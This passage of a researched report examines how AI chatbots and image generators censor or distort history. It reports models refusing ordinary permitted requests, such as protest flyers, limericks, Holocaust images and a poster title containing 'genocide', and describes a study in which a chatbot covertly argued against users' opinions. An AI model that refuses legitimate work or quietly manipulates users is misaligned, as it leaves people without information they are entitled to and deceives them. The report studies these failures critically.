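|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat (Russia) | 7.5% | 33.5% | 38.1% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| YandexGPT (Russia) | 11.6% | 27.0% | 30.5% | 21.1% | 13.4% |
| Gemini, default filters (US) | 4.6% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 8.0% |
| Gemini, filters off (US) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
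| DeepSeek (China) | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o (US) | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

GigaChat comes from Sber, a state-controlled bank, and YandexGPT from the technology company Yandex. No other model refused more than 3.4% of the questions asked in Russian. Noels and colleagues suggest that the two companies tailor their restrictions to a Russian audience. This explanation fits GigaChat better than YandexGPT, which refused almost as often in Spanish (26.1%) as in Russian. Both models also refused more than a fifth of the questions about people born in Africa and in Asian countries other than China, so the restrictions extended beyond Russ​ian figures.

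The higher figures for Gemini are meant to represent what the public sees. The researchers first questioned Gemini with Google's adjustable safety filters off, then repeated the questions with the default settings, which app users can't change. Nearly all the additional refusals were error messages, which suggests that the filters caused them. However, the two runs used different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not account for the whole difference. With the default settings, Gemini refused most often when asked about Americans, perhaps because Google worries more about accusations of bias at home.

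Some of the recorded refusals have nothing to do with censorship. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that two prominent men had that name, an Irish revolutionary leader and an American astronaut. The judge marked this sensible answer as a refusal. Mistral's model refused a question that misspelled the name of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, saying it had no data from after 2023. These two responses count the same as DeepSeek's apology when asked about Liu Xiaobo. A model's response that it has no information about a minor politician may also be accurate, and the study did not separate ignorance from filtering.

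Refusals also distort the count of omissions, because a model that refuses to discuss someone can't be scored for leaving something out. At least 80% of the models accused 47 of the Russian-born figures of an internationally outlawed crime, such as genocide or corruption. In English, GPT-4o left out such an accusation for 23% of these figures, GigaChat for 9% and YandexGPT for 2%. YandexGPT's lower rate therefore doesn't show that it is more candid than GPT-4o.

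### Where the Russian refusals come from

Almost all of GigaChat's refusals in Russian repeated a stock text, which suggests a filter. In Meduza's *‘Certain topics are temporarily restricted’* (2025), journalists asked GigaChat in Russian what had happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and it replied that discussion of certain topics was "temporarily restricted". When they then asked about the photograph known as "Tank Man", it described the army's violence and the many civilian deaths. The stock reply returned when they asked how many people had died. The model clearly had information about the killings, but whether a user could get it depended on small changes in wording.

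A quick test of a newer version supports this. In *Iva's Shortform*, Iva ran GigaChat 3 from its downloadable parameters and asked it 21 questions on subjects sensitive in Russia. When asked in Russian, it refused three questions and gave pro-Russian answers to three others. Qwen, asked 21 comparable questions about China, favored the Chinese Communist Party in 19 answers. An AI model wrote the questions and analyzed the answers, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, Sber seems to have built much less censorship into its model than Alibaba did, and to have relied more on the service around the model to censor answers.

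YandexGPT typically avoided a question by pointing to the company's search engine, as it did when asked about Hunter Biden. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) reports that Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, told a forum in May 2024 that "avoiding the answer is the best thing we can do for now", because a bad answer would probably lead to a ban.

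At the forum, Valery Fadeyev, who heads the president's Human Rights Council, complained that Russian assistants would not answer questions about Bucha when ChatGPT would. Another council member, Igor Ashmanov, said that a child should get one answer and that the same applied to history. These officials wanted answers, so the refusals look like a company's precaution against an unpredictable state, not obedience to an order. In Samokhodskyi's *I tested Russia's AI*, Yandex's Alice later gave Russian speakers the official version of Bucha. Such complaints may be the reason, but nothing published shows this.

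### Russian law and the Soviet past

Russian law also restricts what people may say about history. Since 2014, the criminal code has punished spreading knowingly false information about the Soviet Union's actions in the Second World War. In 2016, a court fined Vladimir Luzgin, a car mechanic from Perm, for reposting an article that said the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Both countries did invade Poland that September. A 2021 law bans public statements that equate the wartime aims and actions of the Soviet leadership with those of Nazi Germany.

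A chatbot that answers a question about 1939 accurately could therefore create legal trouble for its owner. Yet no published study seems to have tested GigaChat or YandexGPT systematically on Soviet history, such as the Gulag or Stalin's pact with Hitler. The closest evidence is an anecdote from May 2024, when the former president Dmitry Medvedev called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" after it avoided a question about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the Second World War era. A study could use questions from the Estonian test described in *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda*, which covers 14 kinds of Russian narrative, including justifications for the wartime annexation of the Baltic states.

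These laws can also affect models built elsewhere, because people in Russia write most of the Russian-language web. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian text by subject as well as by source. They argue that on some subjects this text gives only the state-endorsed view because the law suppresses other views. If they are right, training on Russian text can cause the same censorship bias as training on Chinese text.

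A newer law, in force since September 1, 2026, creates a "sovereign" and a "national" status for large models, which would bring developers state support and possibly a protected market. In return, the model must conform to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", as Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026) explain in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*. These values include patriotism and historical memory, according to T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*. Under the proposed procedure, developers would disclose their filters, and laboratories would test the model's answers and try to bypass its safeguards.

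Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that the government was still drafting the rules in October, so nobody yet knows what a model would be required to say about Stalin. The law can't explain the refusals that Noels and colleagues recorded, because they came well before it. Some Russian models are also built on Chinese ones. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using the parameters of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so it could have inherited some of Alibaba's restrictions.

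### Requests to criticize a government

In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested ten commercial models for its study *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Its seven requests were for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions about a leader or government, an argument for violence against that leader or government, and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

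Each request named an authority in one of ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws that punish some criticism of the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board chose four authorities in each place, such as the king or the government as a whole, and repeated every request five times. It sent the requests in English from an Australian internet address, through programming interfaces with the optional safety filters turned off, and received 13,524 usable replies.

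The refusal rates mentioned earlier, 34% for restrictive governments and 14% for permissive ones, cover only the flyers and ordinary limericks. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive governments. The plausible range runs from 2.8 to 27, which is wide partly because there were only ten places. The average also hides large differences between models, as these eight show:

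| Model | Permissive governments | Restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The models refused 41% of the opinion questions for restrictive and permissive governments alike, and more than 90% of the requests involving violence. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to answer that there was no good reason to protest if the government was restrictive. Their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those cases, compared with 12% for permissive governments. These answers seem to reflect the danger to protesters more than approval of the ruler, although all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions about the Chinese authorities sided with them.

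Speech laws alone don't predict the refusals very well. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Taiwan protects political speech, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about its authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four places with permissive speech laws. Training text about Taiwan's dispute with China may have led the model to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject.

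The Board could not tell whether slanted training text or the companies' caution caused the pattern, but it thinks the more consistent behavior probably comes from post-training. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that many of the effects could come from companies' inadequate checks rather than deliberate censorship.

The models' own explanations do little to explain the pattern of refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Erdogan, with the explanation "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers against King Charles. The Associated Press asked several of the companies about the study and received no immediate reply, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. One of the tested models belongs to Meta, which set up the Board, but the Board says Meta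 had no role in the research.

### How a restriction crosses a border

When a government demands that a social media company remove a lawful post, the company can sometimes block it in that country and leave it visible elsewhere. A restriction that a model learned in training can't be confined in this way, because the same parameters serve users everywhere. If the model has learned to refuse requests that mention Thailand's king, it will refuse them in Brisbane as well as in Bangkok. Other companies then build products on the model, so a campaign group in Australia that uses a writing app may not know which model produced a refusal, or that a Thai law might be the reason for it.

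The Board did not test whether the user's location also matters. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested 15 models with sensitive statements in 13 languages, and connected to the online ones through 12 countries. They saw the most refusals and evasions when connecting through Russia. But only three of the eight online models worked there, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the most restrictive model in the study. The result may therefore reflect which models were available rather than how they treated Russian users.

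Comparing one model's answers across locations gives better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or evaded statements about German politics at a 45% higher rate when the connection came from India than when it came from Germany. The researchers did not repeat their queries, so some of this difference may be due to chance. They also found that OpenAI's and Google's models were unavailable from Russia. Russians who can't get around that block have fewer alternatives to GigaChat and Alice, even if OpenAI and Google censor no answers.

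### The case for caution

A company that refuses to write a flyer against a king may have good reasons. Thailand punishes insults to the monarchy with up to 15 years in prison for each offense, and the company usually can't tell whether a user will hand out the flyer there. Its employees in the country may also be at risk. In September 2021, Google and Apple removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after the authorities threatened to prosecute local staff. A company could also lose a whole market over one answer, as Kraynov feared, and its users there would lose the service.

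These reasons are much stronger for Yandex than for an American company answering someone in Australia. The user there breaks no law, and a refusal doesn't protect anyone in Thailand. If the user might be in danger, the model could write the flyer and add a warning, leaving the decision to the user. Exiles are among the most likely to want such a flyer, and a blanket refusal treats them as if they still lived under the government they left. The results for Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash also show that a company can release a model that writes all of this material. Google did so while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests about restrictive governments, so that model's refusals probably don't reflect a considered company policy.

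Caution makes even less sense for questions about the past. A flyer can draw people to a protest, and most of the models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks. An account of what a dead ruler did is less likely to have that effect, though in Russia it can still lead to prosecution.

The Board wants companies to tell users when a law or government request has influenced an answer, and to name the country. That would work for a filter the company installed on purpose, but not for reluctance the model learned from its training text, because the company may not know about it.

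## Image generators and the depiction of the past

A picture of German soldiers in 1943 has to show their skin color, which a written sentence can leave out. An image generator asked for a scene from the past therefore has to choose many details the user didn't request, including faces, clothes, buildings and background activity, and its wrong choices look as convincing as its right ones.

An image generator may refuse to draw an event, which is hard censorship. It may also draw the wrong people or leave out something essential, such as the chains in a picture of a slave ship. These distortions are soft censorship in the broad sense, whether or not anyone intended to hide anything.

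### From a request to a picture

When someone asks a chatbot for a picture, several programs usually handle the request in turn:

1. A filter checks the request, as in a text chatbot. It can't easily tell a teacher from a neo-Nazi, since both may type "Auschwitz".
2. A language model rewrites the request. Image models work better with long descriptions, so "a soldier" becomes a paragraph about his uniform, pose and surroundings. The developer can tell the language model to vary the ethnicity of people whom the user hasn't described. Without an exception for history, it may then add "Asian" to a request for a German soldier in 1943.
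3. The image model typically starts with random noise and turns it step by step into a picture that fits the description. Where the description leaves something open, the model tends to draw what was typical in its training pictures.
4. Another filter may withhold the finished picture, for example because it contains a swastika.

Filters cause many of the refusals, though a chatbot can also learn to refuse in post-training. Rewriting the user's prompt can put the wrong people in a picture. Omissions can happen without filters or rewriting, because the image model leaves out whatever its training pictures rarely showed.

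### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate images, including images of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing images of Black, Asian and Middle Eastern people in Nazi uniforms and Native Americans dressed as Vikings, as Nover describes in *AI doesn't understand race*. Google then stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

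In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave two reasons for Gemini's image errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group.

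Many people assumed Gemini had been adding words such as "diverse" to users' requests. Raghavan mentions only "tuning", which could mean such hidden instructions, further training of the model, or both. Hidden instructions would have been easier to correct, since a company can rewrite them in an afternoon.

Google tuned its image generator to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. Nover thinks the tuning was probably also meant to compensate for training data in which white people are overrepresented. It could correct a real bias in pictures of doctors today, but it produced false pictures of the German army of 1943. A picture of a Black Nazi soldier also obscures the fact that the Nazis persecuted people because of their race.

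Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff, according to Michigan Public (2024). He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, promised a fix "within weeks", according to Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson in *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI 'censorship'*. Google began restoring the ability to generate pictures of people to paying subscribers at the end of August, about six months later.

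The altered images of soldiers were soft censorship in the broad sense. They resulted from Google's decision to show a variety of people, not from a decision to hide anything about the Second World War.

Midjourney, a competing image generator, made similar pictures that attracted far less attention. Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024) reports that three researchers entered "British slave trader" 100 times, and 96 of the pictures showed Black people. For "British slave owner", the figure was 81. A request for the British Empire colonizing Africa produced Black colonizers and Black colonized people waving the British flag together. When the researchers asked for King Leopold II of Belgium, whose rule in the Congo killed and maimed a great many people, Midjourney drew him as a Black man.

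The researchers did not establish why this happened. Midjourney may have had a diversity setting like Google's, or its training pictures may have linked the word "slave" so strongly with Black people that the model drew Black people in every role. If the second explanation is right, the pictures reflect a stereotype inherited from the training data, even though they look much like Gemini's. Midjourney's filter blocked none of them, but it rejected some requests that only hinted at nudity.

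### The American order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It cites as an example a major AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* identifies Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine as the tools it refers to. The order also cites a model that refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups.

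The order restricts what federal agencies may buy. They may buy only language models developed according to two principles:

- *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledges uncertainty.
- *Ideological neutrality* means that a model does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

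Contracts must include these principles. If a supplier breaks them and does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system.

The order cites pictures, but it covers only models that generate "natural-language responses", so an image generator bought on its own is not automatically included. The budget office's instructions to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), extend the paperwork to image tools only "where practicable".

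Vought requires agencies to ask suppliers of language models for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performed in tests, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency may also ask what kinds of output the filters block, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. The answer to the last question could reveal some of the Chinese restrictions described earlier, if suppliers know about them and answer honestly. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

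Agencies are still putting the order into practice. Pentagon guidance of October 20, 2026, gives buyers template contract wording and restates that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A separate clause for federal contracts took effect the day before. It is mainly meant to protect government data, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft of this clause, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

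The administration argues that Americans of all ages will learn from AI, so a model that puts ideology ahead of accuracy can mislead many people. It says the government should hesitate to regulate models that companies sell privately, but should not buy inaccurate ones itself. The Gemini pictures support at least part of this argument, since Google admitted they were wrong.

Critics see a political aim in the order. Gizmodo places it in the administration's wider campaign to remove references to diverse experiences from government. The order's wording gives this view some support, since it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas it objects to. A historian might use "systemic racism" to explain why banks and federal agencies denied mortgages in Black neighborhoods for decades. A supplier that could lose a contract might train its model to avoid the term, or the subject.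 Vought omits the words "such as DEI" when he restates the neutrality principle, which makes the principle less one-sided but even vaguer.

The order is much weaker than China's rules. It does not require companies to refuse any question, and they can still sell other models to the public. But maintaining a separate model for the government is expensive, so a change made for federal buyers could easily reach everyone else. Nobody seems to have tested whether models' answers about American history changed after the order.

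### Refusals to picture the war and the Holocaust

Soon after the Gemini episode, Nover reported a test of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator at the time. It drew American soldiers in the First World War and any earlier war, but would not draw them in the Second World War or any later one. Midjourney drew many more soldiers, including German ones, but no swastikas.

When the testers asked for a reason, the chatbot replied that such pictures could "glorify or trivialize sensitive historical events". It added that the First World War was further in the past and might be less sensitive. These replies are weak evidence of OpenAI's policy, because a chatbot can produce a plausible reason for a refusal without information about how the filter works.

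Companies' explanations are more general. Raghavan wrote that Google wanted to avoid violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. A truthful picture of a concentration camp could easily be violent. In March 2025, Joanne Jang, who then led model behavior work at OpenAI, wrote that symbols such as swastikas also have educational uses and that banning them completely could prevent serious discussion. OpenAI then began to allow them in some contexts.

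Holocaust educators had made a similar argument the previous autumn. The Landecker Digital Memory Lab at the University of Sussex, directed by Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, advises museums and memorials on technology. According to Computer Weekly's *Researchers say AI fails to describe complexities of Holocaust*, the lab found that image generators refused almost all requests for pictures of the Holocaust. Instead, DALL-E produced a wreath, elderly hands and a barbed wire fence, or something that looked like a ghost in a library.

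In *AI, Holocaust Distortion and Education*, Richardson-Walden admits to some relief that people can't simply "imagine" the Holocaust with these tools. She also reports that users can get around the restrictions, often with questionable results. She worries most that the public may gradually forget the Holocaust if it never appears in the AI people use every day. She wants developers to work with specialists on a middle course between inventing scenes and banning the subject.

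Filters also hinder historians' work. Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson describe researchers who asked an AI system for a conference poster titled "GenAI and Genocide Studies". The system flagged the word "genocide" and suggested "G Studies". In another case, Gemini stopped halfway through digitizing a Nazi document. Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson want companies to publish their filtering criteria and let verified researchers override the filters.

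These refusals are hard censorship. The pictures of wreaths generated instead come close to soft censorship, though few people would mistake a wreath for a camp. No government is known to have ordered the refusals, so they seem to result from companies' caution, as with Copilot and the articles on Gaza.

The restrictions do not stop everyone. By January 2026, social media contained so many AI-generated scenes of concentration camps that German memorial sites published an open letter, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (Gedenkstätten Hamburg, 2026). It describes pictures of crying children behind barbed wire and of reunions between prisoners and liberators that never took place. CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop"* describes a picture of a curly-haired little girl on a tricycle, whom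 a viral post presented as a 13-year-old from Berlin who died at Auschwitz. Some people make these pictures for advertising money and others for political reasons.

At least some generators therefore produce such scenes now, but the posts rarely identify the software. No systematic test seems to have measured how often the leading generators of 2026 refuse requests about the Holocaust, and the near-total refusals of 2024 may no longer be typical.

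The case for refusing is stronger for pictures than for text. The models tested on the Holocaust mostly gave correct written answers, but an invented photograph of an Auschwitz prisoner is false even if every detail is plausible, and deniers can use such fakes to cast doubt on real photographs. A chatbot could avoid much of the problem by showing an archive photograph with its date and source. Archives would first have to digitize and label far more of their collections, a step Richardson-Walden also recommends.

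### Sora's pictures of New Zealand

Filters and rewriting explain only part of what is missing from AI pictures. Olli Hellmann, a political scientist at the University of Waikato, asked OpenAI's Sora for scenes from New Zealand's history between the 1700s and the 1860s, keeping his requests short and open to see what the model would add. In *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias* (2025), he reports that the same request repeatedly produced nearly identical pictures.

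Sora depicted "New Zealand in the 1700s" as a steep forested valley in golden light, with a few Māori as decoration. It left out food gardens and *pā*, the fortified settlements that Māori built in large numbers. Hellmann traces the style to 19th-century colonial painters such as John Gully, whose landscapes made the country look empty and available to settlers. Sora depicted "a Māori in the 1860s" as a dignified man in a cloak, in a sepia studio portrait. In that decade, Māori communities were fighting colonial forces that had come to impose British authority and confiscate land. Other pictures showed Captain Cook as a calm bringer of civilization. According to Scimex's *Colonial bias found in AI-generated images of Aotearoa* (the Māori name for New Zealand), the overall impression is of peaceful and consensual colonization.

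OpenAI has not published Sora's training data, but Hellmann thinks it very likely includes the paintings and photographs that museums have put online, often with little explanation. The portrait fits this well, because European photographers of the 1860s posed Māori in studios and supplied the props. The model reproduced fairly accurately what photographs from that decade look like, including what they leave out.

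Hellmann's article describes recurring patterns but gives no counts, and open requests show only what the model draws by default. A request for a *pā* under attack in 1863 would help show whether Sora can draw Māori resistance when asked. If it can, users who know enough to ask might get a better picture, which is partly why Hellmann puts most hope in teaching people how these systems work. He also suggests adding pictures from Māori archives, with Māori control over their use, and warns that stricter filters could hide colonial violence.

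Sora's depiction of an empty valley is better described as an inherited stereotype than as censorship. It silently omits people's settlements, which makes it soft censorship only in the broadest sense. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or any government wanted to hide the settlements.

### Captions for photographs of "human zoos"

From the 1870s to the 1930s, showmen and governments in Europe and the United States displayed colonized people in zoos, parks and world's fairs, in exhibitions that historians often call human zoos. *'We can see a savage'* (Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, 2025) tests how AI describes photographs of these exhibitions. Alenichev and two of his co-authors had also run the slave trader test.

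In July 2024, they uploaded 100 photographs to Midjourney and used a function that describes a picture in words. They chose photographs that already circulated widely online, which the model had probably seen in training. In total they collected 3,839 captions, but their percentages come from 2,000 of these, 20 for each photograph. They used the others for close reading, until no new themes appeared. A caption could belong to several categories:

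| Harm | Share of 2,000 captions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | 54.5% | "Depicting racial harmony and integration" |
| Essentialism (reducing people to a type) | 41.6% | Loincloths that are not in the picture |
| Othering (making people seem strange or threatening) | 28.4% | "Barbarians" |
| Infantilization | 26.8% | Adults described as children |
| Dehumanization | 11.1% | Swimmers described as "dogs standing on hind legs" |

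About one caption in ten combined at least three of these harms. One photograph shows Ludwig Heck, the director of the Berlin Zoo, with people he had helped kidnap from what is now the Central African Republic. A caption identified him as the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, surrounded by "hopeful beggars in rags". Some captions closely resemble descriptions of the exhibitions in newspapers and posters of the time, even though the training data presumably also included modern criticism of the exhibitions.

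The 54.5% figure covers very different kinds of errors. Cultural erasure includes presenting a human zoo as a happy festival, but also mistaking one people for another or calling traditional clothing a T-shirt. Some of these errors simply reflect the model's limited ability. Alenichev and colleagues acknowledge that assigning captions to categories is subjective, and one person did the coding. They also had no comparison group, such as photographs of European villagers from the same decades, which the model might have mislabeled too. The function they tested writes descriptions that users can turn into new pictures, so it may favor colorful language over accuracy.

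Even with these limits, it is hard to explain words such as "savages" as mere recognition errors. They most likely come from old captions and the many later texts that repeated them. The cheerful captions resemble those from Chinese models that described tanks near Tiananmen as a parade, but there is no evidence that anyone trained Midjourney to write them. The only deliberate restriction in the study was Midjourney's filter, which rejected 34 of the 134 photographs the researchers first tried but did not block the word "savages".

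## Whether these failures reinforce unequal power between cultures

One wrong answer about a massacre or a colonial war does limited damage. The larger worry is that millions of such answers make powerful cultures more powerful still. That argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A chatbot's account of the past depends on who built the model and on the language of the question.
2. These differences favor groups that already have more power.
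3. People rely on the answers, and the answers change what they believe.
4. The people whom the answers misrepresent can't easily correct them.
5. Therefore the inequality grows.

Power here still means being able to choose and correct the accounts that other people find. If the errors affected strong and weak cultures at random, or if hardly anyone believed them, chatbots would mislead people without shifting this power. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because textbooks, films and newspapers also give some cultures more say about the past than others. The inequality grows only if chatbots are more lopsided than the sources they replace.

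### Whom the errors favor

The evidence for the first premise is strong. Many of the differences leave one group of readers misinformed. Others are harmless, since German usage of the word "genocide" differs from English usage, and mentioning disputed killings of Hutu refugees isn't necessarily denial.

The second premise is weaker, partly because "powerful" can describe a government compared with its own citizens or one culture compared with another. The finding from 37 countries, that answers in the local language favor the government more where the press is less free, concerns a government's power over its own citizens. This bias helps Vietnamese officials against Vietnamese critics without giving Vietnam an advantage over France.

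The evidence of inequality between cultures comes from other cases. Models made far more mistakes about the Cambodian genocide in Khmer than in English. Sora depicted New Zealand as empty, as colonial painters had, and Midjourney's captions for photographs of human zoos echoed the showmen's posters. All of this could have happened without anyone intending it, because Europeans had made most of the surviving pictures and Khmer speakers have published relatively little online.

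Some errors favor the weaker side. GPT-3.5 reported more deaths from Israeli airstrikes than Arabic newspapers had, and the models' most common error about the Rwandan genocide contradicted the deniers. Such mistakes may not help the victims much, because an opponent who exposes an inflated death toll can use it to cast doubt on accurate ones. Still, they show that the errors don't simply favor the more powerful side. They tend to favor whoever produced most of the text and pictures on a subject, or could stop others from producing them.

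### Who relies on which models

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates from the company's own device data that about one in six people worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The share was 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) and 14.1% in the Global South. Cambodians and Guineans are therefore less likely than Norwegians to receive a bad answer about their own history. But Norwegians who ask about Cambodia may get a bad answer, and they are unlikely to notice.

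Much of this use has nothing to do with the past, and good figures on historical questions are lacking, so figures on news are the nearest substitute. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports survey results from 2026 in which 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7%. Of those users, 44% trusted the answers. They could check the answers elsewhere, but only 4% regularly clicked through to the sources.

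ChatGPT was by far the most widely used generative AI tool in the six countries surveyed for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). But Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek has 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and that its use in Africa is two to four times the level in other regions. Many people also use Chinese models without choosing them. According to *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, the Chinese model Qwen was the base for 39% of the adapted models that appeared on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025.

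These figures support an argument that Chinese models reduce inequality by offsetting American dominance. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no credit card, which matters more to a student in Nairobi than to one in Boston. It also works in countries that American companies don't serve. Because its weights are open, a developer in Kenya can adapt and run the model without permission, which isn't possible with OpenAI's main models. People who object to a single culture supplying the world's answers therefore have reason to welcome a second supplier.

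The argument is convincing on cost and access but weaker on history, because a second supplier helps only people who can compare the two, and DeepSeek's share is highest where American services are restricted. A Russian who replaces ChatGPT with DeepSeek may read the Kremlin's terms for the invasion of Ukraine. No published test seems to have measured whether Chinese models give more information about African history than American ones do, which is the important question for African users. Both kinds of model learn about Africa mostly from text written by non-Africans, so they may well share the same gaps. Microsoft describes DeepSeek's spread as a way of extending Chinese influence, but it sells competing products.

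Power over historical accounts is therefore divided among American, Chinese and Russian companies and governments, each strongest in different languages and places. This is a good objection to the claim that AI simply extends Western domination, but it is less reassuring for Cambodia and Guinea, which control none of the leading models.

### Whether the answers change beliefs

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested what happens when people learn history from a model. They gave 1,912 Americans accurate summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Some participants read a summary from Wikipedia, while others read one by GPT-4o that had its default framing or a deliberately liberal or conservative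 one. The participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

The default summary shifted opinion by a tenth of a point, though nobody had asked the model to persuade. The effect was small, and Shu and colleagues could not detect it in any group when they looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately. Karell, one of the researchers, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects "could compound" in people who often use chatbots for facts. That is possible, but the experiment measured opinions only once, straight after reading, and it covered views on present-day issues, not beliefs about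 what happened in Seattle.

*Time Machine Experiments*, a 2026 study, comes closer to measuring beliefs about the past. Participants talked with a model trained only on texts from about 1930 and earlier. Afterwards they rated people of a hundred years ago less positively, while their ratings of people today did not change. Their views of what people valued back then changed more than their views of how well those people lived up to their values. This makes sense, because old texts mainly record what people were willing to say in print. A model trained on a narrow archive can evidently pass that archive's picture of an era on to its users.

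A model's influence on people's views may depend less on who made it than on the subject. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured people's views on 12 topics before and after conversations with several models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5. Individual answers moved by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10, although some of that is normal variation in how people answer surveys. The models did not differ significantly in their overall effect. The questions came from earlier citizens' forums, so the result doesn't cover subjects on which Chinese and American models give opposite accounts.

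All these participants read or discussed material the researchers gave them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary life. For eight weeks, 3,160 American voters used a chatbot built by the researchers for help with everyday tasks. One group's version quietly argued against the user's opinion on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Opinions in that group moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

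The hidden campaign's message rarely came up and had little effect when it did. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users never saw the argument. Among those who did, the researchers estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations, still far below the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits exposed them to more than twice as many of these conversations were no more persuaded. One possible reason is that a brief mention in an answer about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. A company or government that wanted to spread its view of history through unrelated conversations would face the same problems of rare mentions and weak effects.

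Someone who asks what happened in 1989, however, has already raised the subject and will read a whole answer about it. Velez and colleagues note that chatbots have the most opportunity to persuade when users bring up politics. A student may also have no earlier opinion to defend. Questions about history therefore probably fall between the two halves of Velez and colleagues' experiment.

None of these studies tested omission, the most common failure in the earlier cases. A refusal or an omission leaves people as uninformed as they were before, without needing to persuade them of anything. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give one group of readers a complete account and another an incomplete one, then test both on the missing facts.

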